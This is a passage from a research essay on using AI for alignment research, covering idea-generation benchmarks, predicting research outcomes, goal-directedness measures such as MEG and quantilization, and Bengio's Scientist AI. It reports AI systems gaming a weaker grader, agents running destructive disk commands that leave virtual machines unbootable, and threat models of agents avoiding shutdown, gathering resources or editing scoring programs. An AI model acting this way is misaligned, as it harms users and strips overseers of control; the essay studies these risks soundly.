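*Priced Guidance* estimates, without ratings, how likely a model is to produce a particular idea that researchers later published. This probability is far too small to measure by letting the model try repeatedly, so Wen, Ma and Liang use a version of Twenty Questions. The model under test asks multiple-choice questions about the unknown idea and assigns a probability to every answer. A second model, the guide, has a summary of the paper and picks the answer that fits. An answer with probability *p* counts as −log₂ *p* bits, so the better the model guesses, the fewer bits it needs. At the end, a third model judges whether the proposed idea matches the paper's central object and mechanism.

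The total, *K* bits, sets a lower bound on the model's chance of reaching the idea alone. If the model drew its answers at random from its own probabilities, it would draw the guide's exact sequence with probability 2^(−*K*), and other sequences might lead to the same idea. The calculation also adds bits for any chance that the judge rejects the idea. In the paper's illustration, an answer with a probability of 0.30 adds 1.74 bits and the whole path comes to 7.38 bits, so the model's chance of reaching the idea without help is at least 1 in 170.

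For real papers the floor is much lower. The test used 87 deep-learning papers from May to September 2026, each the most popular of its day on the website Hugging Face. A check beforehand confirmed that no model could recall them from their titles. The best single model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had a median of 69.9 bits, which puts the floor at about 1 chance in 10²¹. A mixture of Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lowered the median to 55.8 bits, which raises the floor by a factor of about 18,000.

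These low odds are for one specific idea among a vast number of possible ones. A model could have many good ideas without ever reaching that one, and the figure would mean more beside one for human researchers. The breakdown of the bits is more informative. In Opus 5's successful runs, finding the right field took 11.6 bits on average, while missing keywords accounted for 43.7 of the total of 72.2. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues conclude that the missing concepts were usually not among the model's first guesses. Swanson's method has a similar bottleneck, since the hardest part is thinking of blood thickness.

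The study relies on language models to summarise the papers and judge the matches, and some of the ideas models submitted were vague. Popular deep-learning papers are also very different from conceptual alignment research. And a model that can produce a good idea once in many attempts may be unable to identify it among the others.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, trained models to write proposals that resemble later papers. They gave each model a research question and up to five earlier papers, and another language model scored how closely the proposal matched the most similar later paper. Before training, the largest model they tested scored 62.6 with the question alone, 63.0 with the question and the papers, and 51.3 with the papers alone. The earlier papers therefore added almost nothing once the untrained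 model had the question, which is discouraging for anyone who wants it to connect works. However, the question came from a later paper and gave away part of the direction.

Training raised the score to 69.7. Graduate students then compared 60 of the trained model's proposals with proposals drawn from published papers. They preferred the model's proposal in 25 cases and the published one in 25, and judged 10 to be ties. A coding agent carried out two further proposals, and one of them improved accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 4.17%. Both results are encouraging, but two experiments are too few to show how often the proposals work. The score also favors ideas that other people were about to have anyway, so an original link that nobody pursued would score badly.

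The raw output of an automated assistant looks different from these selected results. The developer of one such assistant, Liz Lemma, gave it two papers, one on auctioning the sponsored questions that a chatbot suggests and one on incomplete contracts in AI alignment. About half an hour later it had produced four complete papers. One of them, "Query Steering", concerns a chatbot that can suggest either a more informative question or a more profitable one. According to the paper, the chatbot steers the user towards profit when

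Δ*V* ≤ *w* Δ*B*

Here Δ*V* is what the user loses, Δ*B* is the extra revenue, and *w* is the weight that the chatbot gives to revenue.

The formula is true almost by definition, because a system that maximises the user's value plus *w* times revenue will choose the profitable question whenever the weighted revenue is at least as large as the user's loss. The result may be new for chatbots. It would become useful if somebody could estimate *w* for a real product, but the inequality gives no way to do that. Liz Lemma's developer admits that some assumptions and conclusions in the papers don't hold up, but he expects the papers to have some value on average. He suggests having human or AI voters and reviewers pick out the good ones.

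### Choosing among ideas

When ideas are this easy to generate, it matters a lot whether anyone can pick the good ones without trying them all. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two methods from the same conference paper had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of methods and gave it a search agent that could retrieve only papers from before June 2024. The system was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

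Models without this training scored around 50%, which Wen, Si and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That is slightly harsh, because they asked each question twice with the methods in a different order and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Random answers would score 25% under that rule. GPT-4.1 did much better with summaries of full papers than with abstracts alone, scoring 53.0% and 38.8% respectively on a sample of 600 pairs.

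The study also compared the system with 25 NLP experts on 45 difficult pairs. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). This lead of seven pairs could shrink considerably in a larger test. Alignment was one of the five topics and contributed at most 12 pairs. The system did about as well (63.6%) on unpublished ideas that it could not have seen. Adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas had little effect on its judgments.

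Models did worse on a test specific to AI safety. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals with confident judgments and a clear gap between the two. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these judgments 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, and almost all the models were close to chance.

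*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, while Jiaxin Wen and colleagues' study measures how well results are predicted, and the experts in that study did no better than chance. A model that disagrees with safety researchers could therefore be right. But nobody can check this for most safety proposals without running them, and conceptual work may involve no experiment to run. Predictions have been most successful in areas where results are also easiest to test.

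An imperfect judge can still save time. Suppose 5 of 100 ideas are good, and a judge classifies single ideas correctly 77% of the time. It would pass about 4 good ideas and 22 bad ones, so a researcher would read 26 ideas instead of 100 and miss one good idea. Reading only the ideas the judge rates highest brings back the optimizer's curse, because the top of a long list contains the ideas the judge overrated most.

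### Learning from researchers

A model that reads papers and forum posts sees mainly finished work. The failed attempts and the reasons for dropping them are mostly missing, and these may be what a model needs to learn which links to pursue. One proposal from 2023 is for alignment researchers to record how they work by saving the edit histories of documents and code, recording meetings and screens, and sometimes explaining their thinking aloud. A developer could then train a model to predict a researcher's next change to a half-finished draft.

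Edit histories take almost no effort to collect, since Google Docs already keeps them. Spoken commentary takes more time. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, once filmed himself working on a small problem and estimated that narrating his normal work would make it take 10–20% longer. Recordings also raise privacy and security problems, particularly when they contain confidential research. A model that imitates researchers may not become much better than they are, but it should be less likely than a model trained for high ratings to find tricks that win ratings without good work.

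Those tricks appear when models are trained on expert feedback. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to write 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment on an alignment proposal. They used about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing, all from two research training programmes. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, graded the plans in place of human experts.

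Training directly on Opus's scores took up to the order of 100,000 graded samples and raised the average score by 18 points. No group of human experts could grade that many plans, so Ye and Benton looked for ways to train with fewer. When a copy of Haiku graded the plans instead, the scores it gave kept rising, while Opus's scores rose and then fell. The Haiku being trained had learned to get high scores from the weaker grader, an example of Goodhart's law in an experiment about alignment research. Stopping training when Opus's scores peaked gave 39% of the 18-point gain.

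They then tried to improve the weaker grader with Opus's written comments. Adding guidance from the comments to the grader's instructions gave about 35% of the gain, no better than before. Fine-tuning the grader on the full comments, with new ones collected during training, gave the whole gain with a tenth of the expert samples. In a parallel experiment on short stories, a grader that learned only from Opus's numerical scores was much easier to fool.

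A tenth of 100,000 plans is still 10,000. At ten minutes each, human experts would need nearly 1,700 hours to assess them, or most of a working year for one person. Using Opus saves that time, but the near-chance results in *TASTE* make a language model a doubtful substitute for safety researchers. The scores also measure how good a plan looks to Opus, and a plan that looks good can still lead to an uninformative experiment.

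## What "weakly goal-directed" means

The systems described so far find texts, propose links and rate ideas, and a person decides what happens next. In the second stage of the proposal, the system has a goal and uses it to make some of those decisions itself. The size of this change depends on what it means for a system to have a goal and what makes a goal weak.

### Goals, ability and autonomy

A system is goal-directed to the extent that it chooses actions because of their likely outcomes. One way to check is to change what the actions lead to. Suppose an agent has a method that reduces sycophancy in one model, and somebody swaps in another model on which the method fails. A goal-directed agent switches to a different method, while a fixed script runs the old one again. Psychologists similarly distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit, which changes fairly little when the value of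 its results changes. Many systems fall in between. For example, an agent may respond to a drop in its test score but ignore signs that the score has stopped measuring anything useful.

Goal-directedness differs from capability, which is how well a system could do if it used all its abilities. It also differs from autonomy, which is how much a system does without a person approving its steps. A program that downloads new papers every night for ten years is very autonomous but hardly goal-directed. An assistant that asks permission before every search has little autonomy, but it may still be goal-directed if it chooses each search for what it is likely to find.

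A system also doesn't pursue a goal just because somebody has assigned it a task. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to build two towers of roughly equal height from blocks it could measure only inaccurately. The model measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then used the single measurements anyway. It was able to do the task better, but used only part of that ability.

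### Three readings of "weak"

"Weakly goal-directed" could mean that a system is not very capable, that its goal is narrow and bounded, or that it pursues its goal only moderately hard. A system can be weak in one of these senses and strong in the others.

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines et al., 2025) tested nine models as agents that operate a desktop computer, using 90 tasks that contained hidden harms, missing information, or contradictory and impossible requests. Another language model judged whether the agent set out to do something undesirable and whether it succeeded. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, set out to do so in 88.8% of the tasks and succeeded in 17.7%. Claude Opus 4 set out to do so in 63.3% and succeeded in 38.9%. The small model did less damage only because it was worse at carrying out its plans, and that protection would disappear if a developer replaced it with a stronger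 one.

The average across all nine models was 80.8%, but this is a poor guide to ordinary work because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour. One task shows that a narrow goal does not guarantee moderate effort. Agents had to create a 20,000 GB swap partition, which is disk space used as extra memory, on a machine with far too little space. The goal covered one disk, and the agents had at most 15 steps. After failing with the mouse and menus, they turned to powerful disk-editing commands and sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start.

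The reverse is possible too. An agent with the very broad goal of making AI safer could stop at the first decent idea. Quantilization is a formal version of this restraint. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the definition starts with a base distribution *P* over the options, which might be the plans a human researcher would write, and a fraction *q*. The system ranks the options by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. Leaving aside ties at the cutoff, the probability of picking option *x* is

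*Q*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / *q* if *x* is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise.

With 1,000 equally likely plans and *q* = 0.1, a quantilizer has a 1% chance of choosing each of the best 100. If the top-scoring plan rigs the test, a system that maximizes the score will always choose it, while a quantilizer will choose it one time in a hundred. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this "optimizing less hard" and raises the problem of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. This matters because a quantilizer can make an option up to 1/*q* times as likely as it was under *P*. If 5% of the plans rig the test and all of them score in the top tenth, the quantilizer will pick one of them half the time.

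The staged proposal relies on the second reading, a goal with fixed limits. It can't rely on low capability, because a system too weak to do harm may also be too weak to do useful research. Having the system pursue its goal with only moderate effort would be an additional precaution.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can credit a system with a goal when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The paper proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random.

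The calculation needs a utility function *U*, which gives every outcome a number according to how well it serves the goal. It also needs a prediction of what a system pursuing *U* would do. Since such a system might be good or bad at it, MacDermott and colleagues make one prediction for every average utility that a system could achieve. Each prediction is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of every action in every situation. They choose the policy that achieves the required average and is otherwise as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing else about the system. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name. If Π is the set of these policies and π is the system's actual policy, then

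MEG(π) = max over π′ in Π of E[ Σ ( ln π′(*D* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each one, *D* is the action taken, *s* is the information available and *n* is the number of possible actions. The first logarithm is high when π′ gave the action a high probability, and the second is high when random choice would have done so. E is the average over what the system actually does, and the maximum selects the policy in Π that best predicts the system's behavior.

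For a single decision, the policies in Π have the form

π′(*d* | *s*) = exp(β × E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β × E[*U* | *d*′, *s*])

where the sum in the denominator covers all possible actions *d*′. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy takes the best action more and more reliably.

Suppose a search agent chooses between two links, one of which leads to a relevant paper. Let *U* be +1 for that link and −1 for the other, and suppose the agent picks the right one 90% of the time. The best prediction also gives the right link a probability of 0.9, which requires β = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The average log-probability is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325. Random choice gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693, so the MEG is −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

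| How often the agent picks the goal-serving link | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

MEG measures the evidence that an agent is pursuing a given goal. If the agent makes ten such choices and gets nine right, that sequence is about 40 times as probable under the goal hypothesis as under random choice. Longer tasks provide more evidence and allow higher scores, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

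The last row of the table looks odd because an agent that never picks the right link is as unlikely to be choosing by accident as one that always does. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark this case.

### What MEG misses

A policy gets a low MEG score when its goal is easy to reach, because many other policies would also succeed. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, the best possible policy scored lower. An agent can also score low because it is bad at reaching a goal, even if it isn't indifferent to it. For example, a mouse with a poor sense of smell will often walk away from cheese and score low, however hungry it is.

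A more serious problem for safety is that the observer has to choose which outcomes to consider. If an agent's actions mainly serve to keep its program running, it may seem almost aimless to an observer who looks only at how many relevant papers it finds. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not establish its absence. Including every outcome doesn't solve the problem either. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore reveal little.

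*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* adds the problem of how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Similarly, a research agent may be trying to reduce sycophancy or to raise the score on a sycophancy test. The two goals predict the same actions until the agent finds a way to raise the score without reducing sycophancy, so an observer could see strong goal-directedness in every run and still be wrong about the goal.

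The same paper considers two mice that watch each other's moves. To predict one mouse, the observer has to model how that mouse interprets the other's moves, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Research agents that share a forum, like the nine copies of Claude in Anthropic's experiment, raise the same difficulty.

### Measuring how far models use their abilities

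Everitt and colleagues separate effort from ability by comparing a model with itself. If *R* is its average result on a task, *R*₀ the average result of random actions, and *R*\* the average it would get by making full use of its abilities, then

goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

A score of 1 means the model fully uses its relevant abilities, and 0 means it does no better than random. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, and random choice gives 15 cm on average. If a model could reach 17 cm with its measuring skill but reaches only 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring skill allows.

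The hard part is finding *R*\*. Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts, tested the model on each part separately, and used its errors on the parts to simulate how well it should do on the whole task. In the two-block task, each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and readings had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. The model could take unlimited readings. In the second task, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. In the third, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes appeared. The fourth was the same, except that the model had to measure the heights itself.

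Eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI took the tests in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and fell short mainly on tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given pair of towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to work out which towers to build.

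The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something general about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but did not bring it up to its estimated ability. The Gemini models usually did better when led through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, so the length of the text was not the main cause of the shortfall.

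A low score could have other explanations. For example, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block 20 times. The tests left out reasoning models because these models often made up the environment's replies. The results come from one toy world and from models that are now well out of date.

### Newer tests

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also examined the model's internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids with walls to reach a goal square. They then used separately trained classifiers to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its internal activity, and got around 70% of the squares right.

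The purpose was to distinguish mistakes caused by a wrong picture of the grid from failures to pursue the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many mistakes may therefore have come from a wrong picture. Some moves would fit the reconstruction by luck, though, because there are only four directions and sometimes more than one is right. Changing the internal activity in a single layer also didn't change the model's moves, so the study doesn't show that the model acts on the reconstructed picture.

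Arghal and colleagues also tested how the model handled intermediate goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

For current models, the nearest evidence is *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The paper used the benchmark scores of 15 models to predict how well each would carry out banking tasks for customers, on a scale of 0 to 100. Claude Fable 5 did 8 points better than predicted and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly 14 points worse. Broadly the same models stood out when the tasks were split into separate groups. This supports the distinction between having an ability and using it, but the paper compares each model with other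 models rather than with its own best performance. An agent might also fall short because it handles the bank's rules badly, which has little to do with how hard it pursues the customer's goal.

### Limits that make a goal weak

People can limit a research system's goal in at least six ways. The examples here are for an agent working on sycophancy.

| Limit | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
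| Subject | Sycophancy in one small model | Which methods the agent tries |
| Horizon | Only results within 48 hours count | Files and trained models that outlast the run |
| Resources | One graphics processor and a fixed budget | Harmful actions that cost little |
| Permitted means | A list of commands, with no internet access | Unforeseen uses of a permitted command |
| Stopping rule | Stop after training 50 models | What happens before the agent stops |
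| No memory between runs | Erase the agent's notes afterwards | Information passed on in its published results |

The limits work best together. A budget does little to stop a destructive command that uses little of it, but a list of permitted commands could exclude that command. Erasing an agent's notes prevents it from building up a plan over several runs, but also makes it likely to repeat failed experiments, which is why Chen and colleagues let their agents keep a memory file.

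How people impose a limit matters as much as the limit itself. A 48-hour limit written in the prompt works only if the agent follows the instruction, while a separate program that cuts off the agent's processor after 48 hours works only if the agent cannot interfere with it. A stopping rule should also refer to something a program can count. "Stop when you are confident in the result" sets no real limit, because one more check can nearly always add a little confidence.

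### Four cases

A search engine returns the passages closest to a question. It could score highly on MEG for the goal "return the most similar passages", since that goal predicts its output perfectly. But the engine does not choose between actions based on their consequences, and it would keep ranking passages the same way even if its results stopped helping anyone. Under the definition used here, it is hardly goal-directed, even though the people who built it had a goal.

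A search agent that stops after 50 papers is goal-directed to some degree, because it changes its queries when the results are poor. It is a clear case of a weakly goal-directed system because its subject, tools and target are all narrow. However, if the agent must find 50 *relevant* papers and only 40 exist, its task is impossible, like that of the agents that had to create the oversized partition. Setting a maximum number of searches would fix this.

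An agent that spends 48 hours improving a benchmark score, much like the agents in the recent alignment experiments, is much more goal-directed than the search agent because it plans, runs experiments and drops methods that fail. It still counts as weakly goal-directed if people have fixed its subject, processor, commands and finishing time, but only in the second sense. It may be very capable, and within those limits it may push the score as high as it can by trying hundreds of methods and keeping whichever scores highest. The limits do not stop it from raising the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the benchmark.

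The instruction to "solve alignment" sets no boundary on subject or time, and nobody has a test that would show when the work is done. A chatbot without tools will probably respond with an essay and then stop. If an agent with internet access and an open budget gets the same instruction, the resulting system is not weakly goal-directed, even if the model is too limited to get far. Classifying a system therefore requires looking at the tools and limits around the model as well as the wording of the task.

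### Bounded tasks and unbounded subgoals

A bounded goal specifies a result but may not restrict how the agent reaches it. An agent with 48 hours to raise a score would probably do better with a hundred processors than with one, and it would do worse if somebody switched it off after 20 hours. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown are useful for so many goals that writers on AI risk call them convergent instrumental subgoals. They have no natural upper limit, because a little more computing power or protection can nearly always make success slightly more likely. Even the agent that needs only 50 papers could keep gathering resources to make sure it has counted them correctly.

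A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues supports part of this argument. If a system can affect an outcome only through certain intermediates, its MEG for those intermediates is at least as high as its MEG for the outcome. For example, an agent that can affect its benchmark score only through the model it submits must be at least as goal-directed towards that model's properties as towards the score. If the agent can also edit the scoring program, the program becomes one of the intermediates. The theorem shows why the means available to an agent matter even when its final goal is harmless, but it does not show that subgoals grow without limit.

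One reply is to limit the agent's means as well as its goal. An agent that cannot rent processors or reach its off switch cannot act on subgoals such as gaining computing power or avoiding shutdown, however much they would raise its score. This answers the objection to the extent that the barriers hold, which the safety evidence has to show for each system. It also changes what "weak" describes, because the restraint now comes from the system's surroundings, and the system might behave quite differently without them.

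Another reply is to have the system optimize less hard, for example by quantilizing. This makes extreme plans unlikely if they are rare in the base distribution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, expects that limiting optimization in this general way would significantly reduce performance and doubts that it would be worthwhile. In the earlier example, if the quality of the 1,000 plans follows a normal distribution, the best plan is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, while a random pick from the top 100 is about 1.8 above it. The developer would give up nearly half the possible gain, although some of that gain might have been illusory because of the optimizer's curse.

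The DeepMind paper is more favourable to short planning horizons, where training never rewards an action for consequences beyond a set time, so the system has no incentive to learn long schemes. The paper cites Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who combined short-sighted training with approval of individual steps and avoided multi-step reward hacking. The approach is harder to apply to research, because a good first experiment may be valuable only for what it makes possible a day later. Someone then has to judge the experiment before its results are in, and both people and models have trouble predicting which research ideas will work.

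Real systems may also not behave like the agent in the objection. The models that Everitt and colleagues tested did not take even a few extra measurements when these were free and unlimited, so they were unlikely to seize computing power in order to measure better. The agents that damaged their own virtual machines are evidence to the contrary. Both sets of models date from 2025 or earlier, and together they suggest that a model can neglect useful steps in one task and go much too far in another. Neither result shows an agent gathering resources without limit, but the second shows that an agent can do damage even when given a small, bounded task and only 15 steps.

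## Whether useful research requires a system with goals

Even a small, bounded goal can lead an agent to do damage. The usual argument for giving a research system a goal anyway is that it would be of little use without one. A system that only searches and suggests links leaves the rest of a project to people. On this view, it can take over much more of that work only if it chooses actions by their expected results.

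### The argument from usefulness

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, an essay written with the AI systems of 2024 in mind, argues in detail that useful research requires a system with goals. It concerns projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. For alignment research, this means a system that would make the work go 30 times faster.

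The argument starts from the claim that research largely consists of choosing what to look at next. The essay compares research to asking a baker for a cake and leaving the steps to them, rather than giving exact instructions. A team can ask for a model that keeps to correct answers under pressure, but it can't list the experiments in advance, because each one depends on how the earlier ones turned out.

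The next claim is that choosing well requires a model of which actions lead to which results. A developer could in principle prepare a response to every obstacle beforehand instead, but this would take far more computing power than working out each response when the obstacle appears. If a project meets 20 obstacles in turn, each one of ten possible kinds, and the right response depends on everything that came before, a complete list needs about 10²⁰ entries. A list also fails when a new kind of obstacle appears. Scientists on the Manhattan Project invented Monte Carlo methods to calculate difficult integrals, and no list drawn up before the project could have included them.

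Finally, a system that uses such a model to pick its actions is goal-directed, more or less by definition. The essay describes a purely outcome-based goal as one for which

P(success | future state, actions) = P(success | future state)

Whether an agent achieved a goal depends only on the outcome, while whether it obeyed a constraint, such as "never train on test questions", depends on what it did, whatever the final score. Most real tasks combine the two, as chess combines the goal of checkmate with rules about which moves are legal.

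If all this is right, strong help with research requires goal-directedness. A model that can get past obstacles nobody foresaw must somehow choose actions for their results, whether it gained that ability from pretraining or reinforcement learning. The usefulness of a model that answers questions is little evidence about such a model. This weakens the hopeful argument that better language models could do research without goals because current ones are useful, seem to have no goals, and would not gain them from a little fine-tuning.

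This conclusion is weaker than it may sound. The essay treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, with the example of a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but not from a fall. It also accepts that a capable system need not pursue its goal by any means necessary. And a system may be able to pursue whatever goal people give it without having a lasting goal of its own. One reply is that long projects push a system towards a lasting goal, because an agent that drops its question whenever a more interesting one appears gets less done and has a reason to correct this. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is.

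The essay warns that developers can't reliably choose which goal a system ends up with. Suppose they train a model to solve puzzles and penalise it whenever it hacks the program that checks the solutions. It may learn not to cheat, or it may come to believe, falsely, that hacking doesn't work. These outcomes look the same until the model discovers its mistake.

The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that the AI system, rather than the person using it, does the choosing. Abram Demski rejects this assumption in his proposal for a collaborator. In his Scientist AI proposal, Yoshua Bengio accepts that somebody has to choose by results, but rejects the claim that a system that models results must itself have goals. The idea of asking a model to predict what a researcher would write also conflicts with that claim, since the goals would belong to the researcher.

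### A collaborator that leaves direction to the researcher

Demski wrote *LLMs for Alignment Research* after disappointing conversations with models from early 2024 and before, mostly Claude 2 and GPT-4. The contrast with programming puzzled him, because he expected the models to turn ordinary language into axioms, as a mathematical philosopher does, about as well as they turn it into code. When the code was bad, he could keep pointing out problems until it worked, but when Claude tried structured reasoning about alignment, it was usually wrong.

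He thinks this may be partly because mathematical philosophy is harder and partly because there is less of it to train on. He also admits that the difference may reflect his own skills, since language models help beginners more than experts and he may be a better safety researcher than programmer. Claude 3, which had just come out, seemed somewhat better. None of this is good evidence about the models of 2026, but his main proposal, about how people and models should divide the work, doesn't depend on the models being bad.

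Demski thinks AI companies and their customers are biased towards autonomy. They want a system that takes a request and delivers a finished product. He compares such a system to a nervous intern in the first week of a job. His brother once told Bing's chatbot that he was thinking of making a role-playing game. The chatbot immediately produced a sensible but generic list of advice, although his brother had a specific idea in mind and hadn't finished explaining it. A good collaborator would have asked what kind of game he meant.

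He gives several reasons for the bias toward autonomy. Autonomous systems are often easier to train. A developer who wants a model to produce whole pictures needs only finished art, while data on how artists revise their work is harder to get. Autonomous systems are also easier to imagine, because collaboration requires an interface designed around how experts work. And they appeal to the people who control budgets. His brother's boss looked forward to getting code at the push of a button, but his brother, who worked with the code every day, could see why that would not be enough.

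Many researchers picture an aligned system as one that learns human values and then acts on them. Demski is drawn to the idea that an aligned system should instead increase people's ability to act for themselves. He contrasts social media sites, which capture attention, with wikis, which people use for their own purposes. He admits that his idea is less precise than the first.

His proposed tools would let researchers teach a model as they use it. A researcher would highlight the faulty part of an answer, such as an invented reference, and choose or write a correction. This would replace the thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives too little information and trains the model to please. The system would then propose changes to its "constitution", the written principles that guide it, so that it could catch similar faults in future. Before accepting a change, the researcher would see examples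 of its effects and could revise it. Over time, the model would become something like a wiki for the safety community, and would also learn how researchers like to work.

The preview matters because a correction can have unintended effects. Anthropic trained Claude with a technique called Constitutional AI, and Demski found that Claude kept proposing it as the answer to whatever alignment problem they were discussing. Anthropic had presumably wanted Claude only to know some basic facts about itself. A model that takes corrections from many researchers could pick up many such habits.

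The tools also depend on users who have their own approach to alignment. Demski warns that a team whose whole approach is to use AI to accelerate alignment is "solving for X in the equation 'use AI to accelerate X'". Such a team might have only the amount of output to judge a tool by, while a researcher with a separate approach can tell whether the tool helped with, say, a theory of how agents reason about themselves.

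The main objection to a collaborator is speed. A system doing new research must learn facts and skills as it goes, and *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* describes what happens if a person directs that learning. The person has to understand both the problem and the gaps in the system's abilities, and the system then moves only as fast as the person can follow. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose directing the work takes a tenth of the time that the whole project used to take, and the assistant does the other nine tenths 50 times faster. The project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

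1 / (0.1 + 0.9/50) ≈ 8.5

Even an infinitely fast assistant couldn't raise this speedup above 10. To reach the essay's factor of 30, the researcher's share of the work would have to be below about 3.3%. Researchers could cut their share by approving whatever the system suggests, but then the system would in effect direct the research, and the person could stop only the obviously harmful steps.

The reply is that 8.5 times is a great deal. The essay gives no reason for the figure of 30, and it accepts that keeping a person in the decision loop is fine for some tasks. But it also warns that a less careful developer could accidentally release a misaligned AI, so whether a collaborator is enough depends partly on how much time there is before that happens. The collaborator isn't entirely free of goals, because asking a researcher good questions means choosing them for what the answers will reveal.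 But Demski's proposal does avoid a system that sets the direction of the research.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to remove goals from the model altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, argues that the safest kind of AI is not an agent. The paper traces much of the danger to training by reward. In one well-known experiment, an agent was trained to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video-game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. The reward was correctly given for collecting the coin, but during training the agent could also earn it by just heading for the end of the level.

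A more capable agent might learn that its rewards always came from a number in a computer's memory, and try to take control of that number. The paper compares this agent to a bear that does tricks for fish as a cub but can take the fish once it is fully grown.

A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gave a more exact design. The paper comes from LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. Its central component, the Predictor, answers one type of question: how likely is the statement *y*, given the context *x*? Training moves its answer towards

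*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

Here *P*₀ is a broad set of starting beliefs and *D*ₙ is a dataset of *n* records. The right-hand side is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that someone with those starting beliefs should give to *y* after seeing the data.

Before training, a program labels every record either as a fact, such as a direct measurement or a proven theorem, or as something that somebody said. If a chatbot user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the program records only that the user wrote this. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a separate statement with its own probability, and the Predictor has to treat it as one possible explanation of what the user wrote, alongside the possibility that the user is mistaken. The Predictor should learn what the world is like, given that people wrote these things, whereas an ordinary language model learns what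 people are likely to write next.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true, and the system combines these estimates into its answer. People can read the intermediate statements as an explanation.

### Why the Predictor should have no preferences

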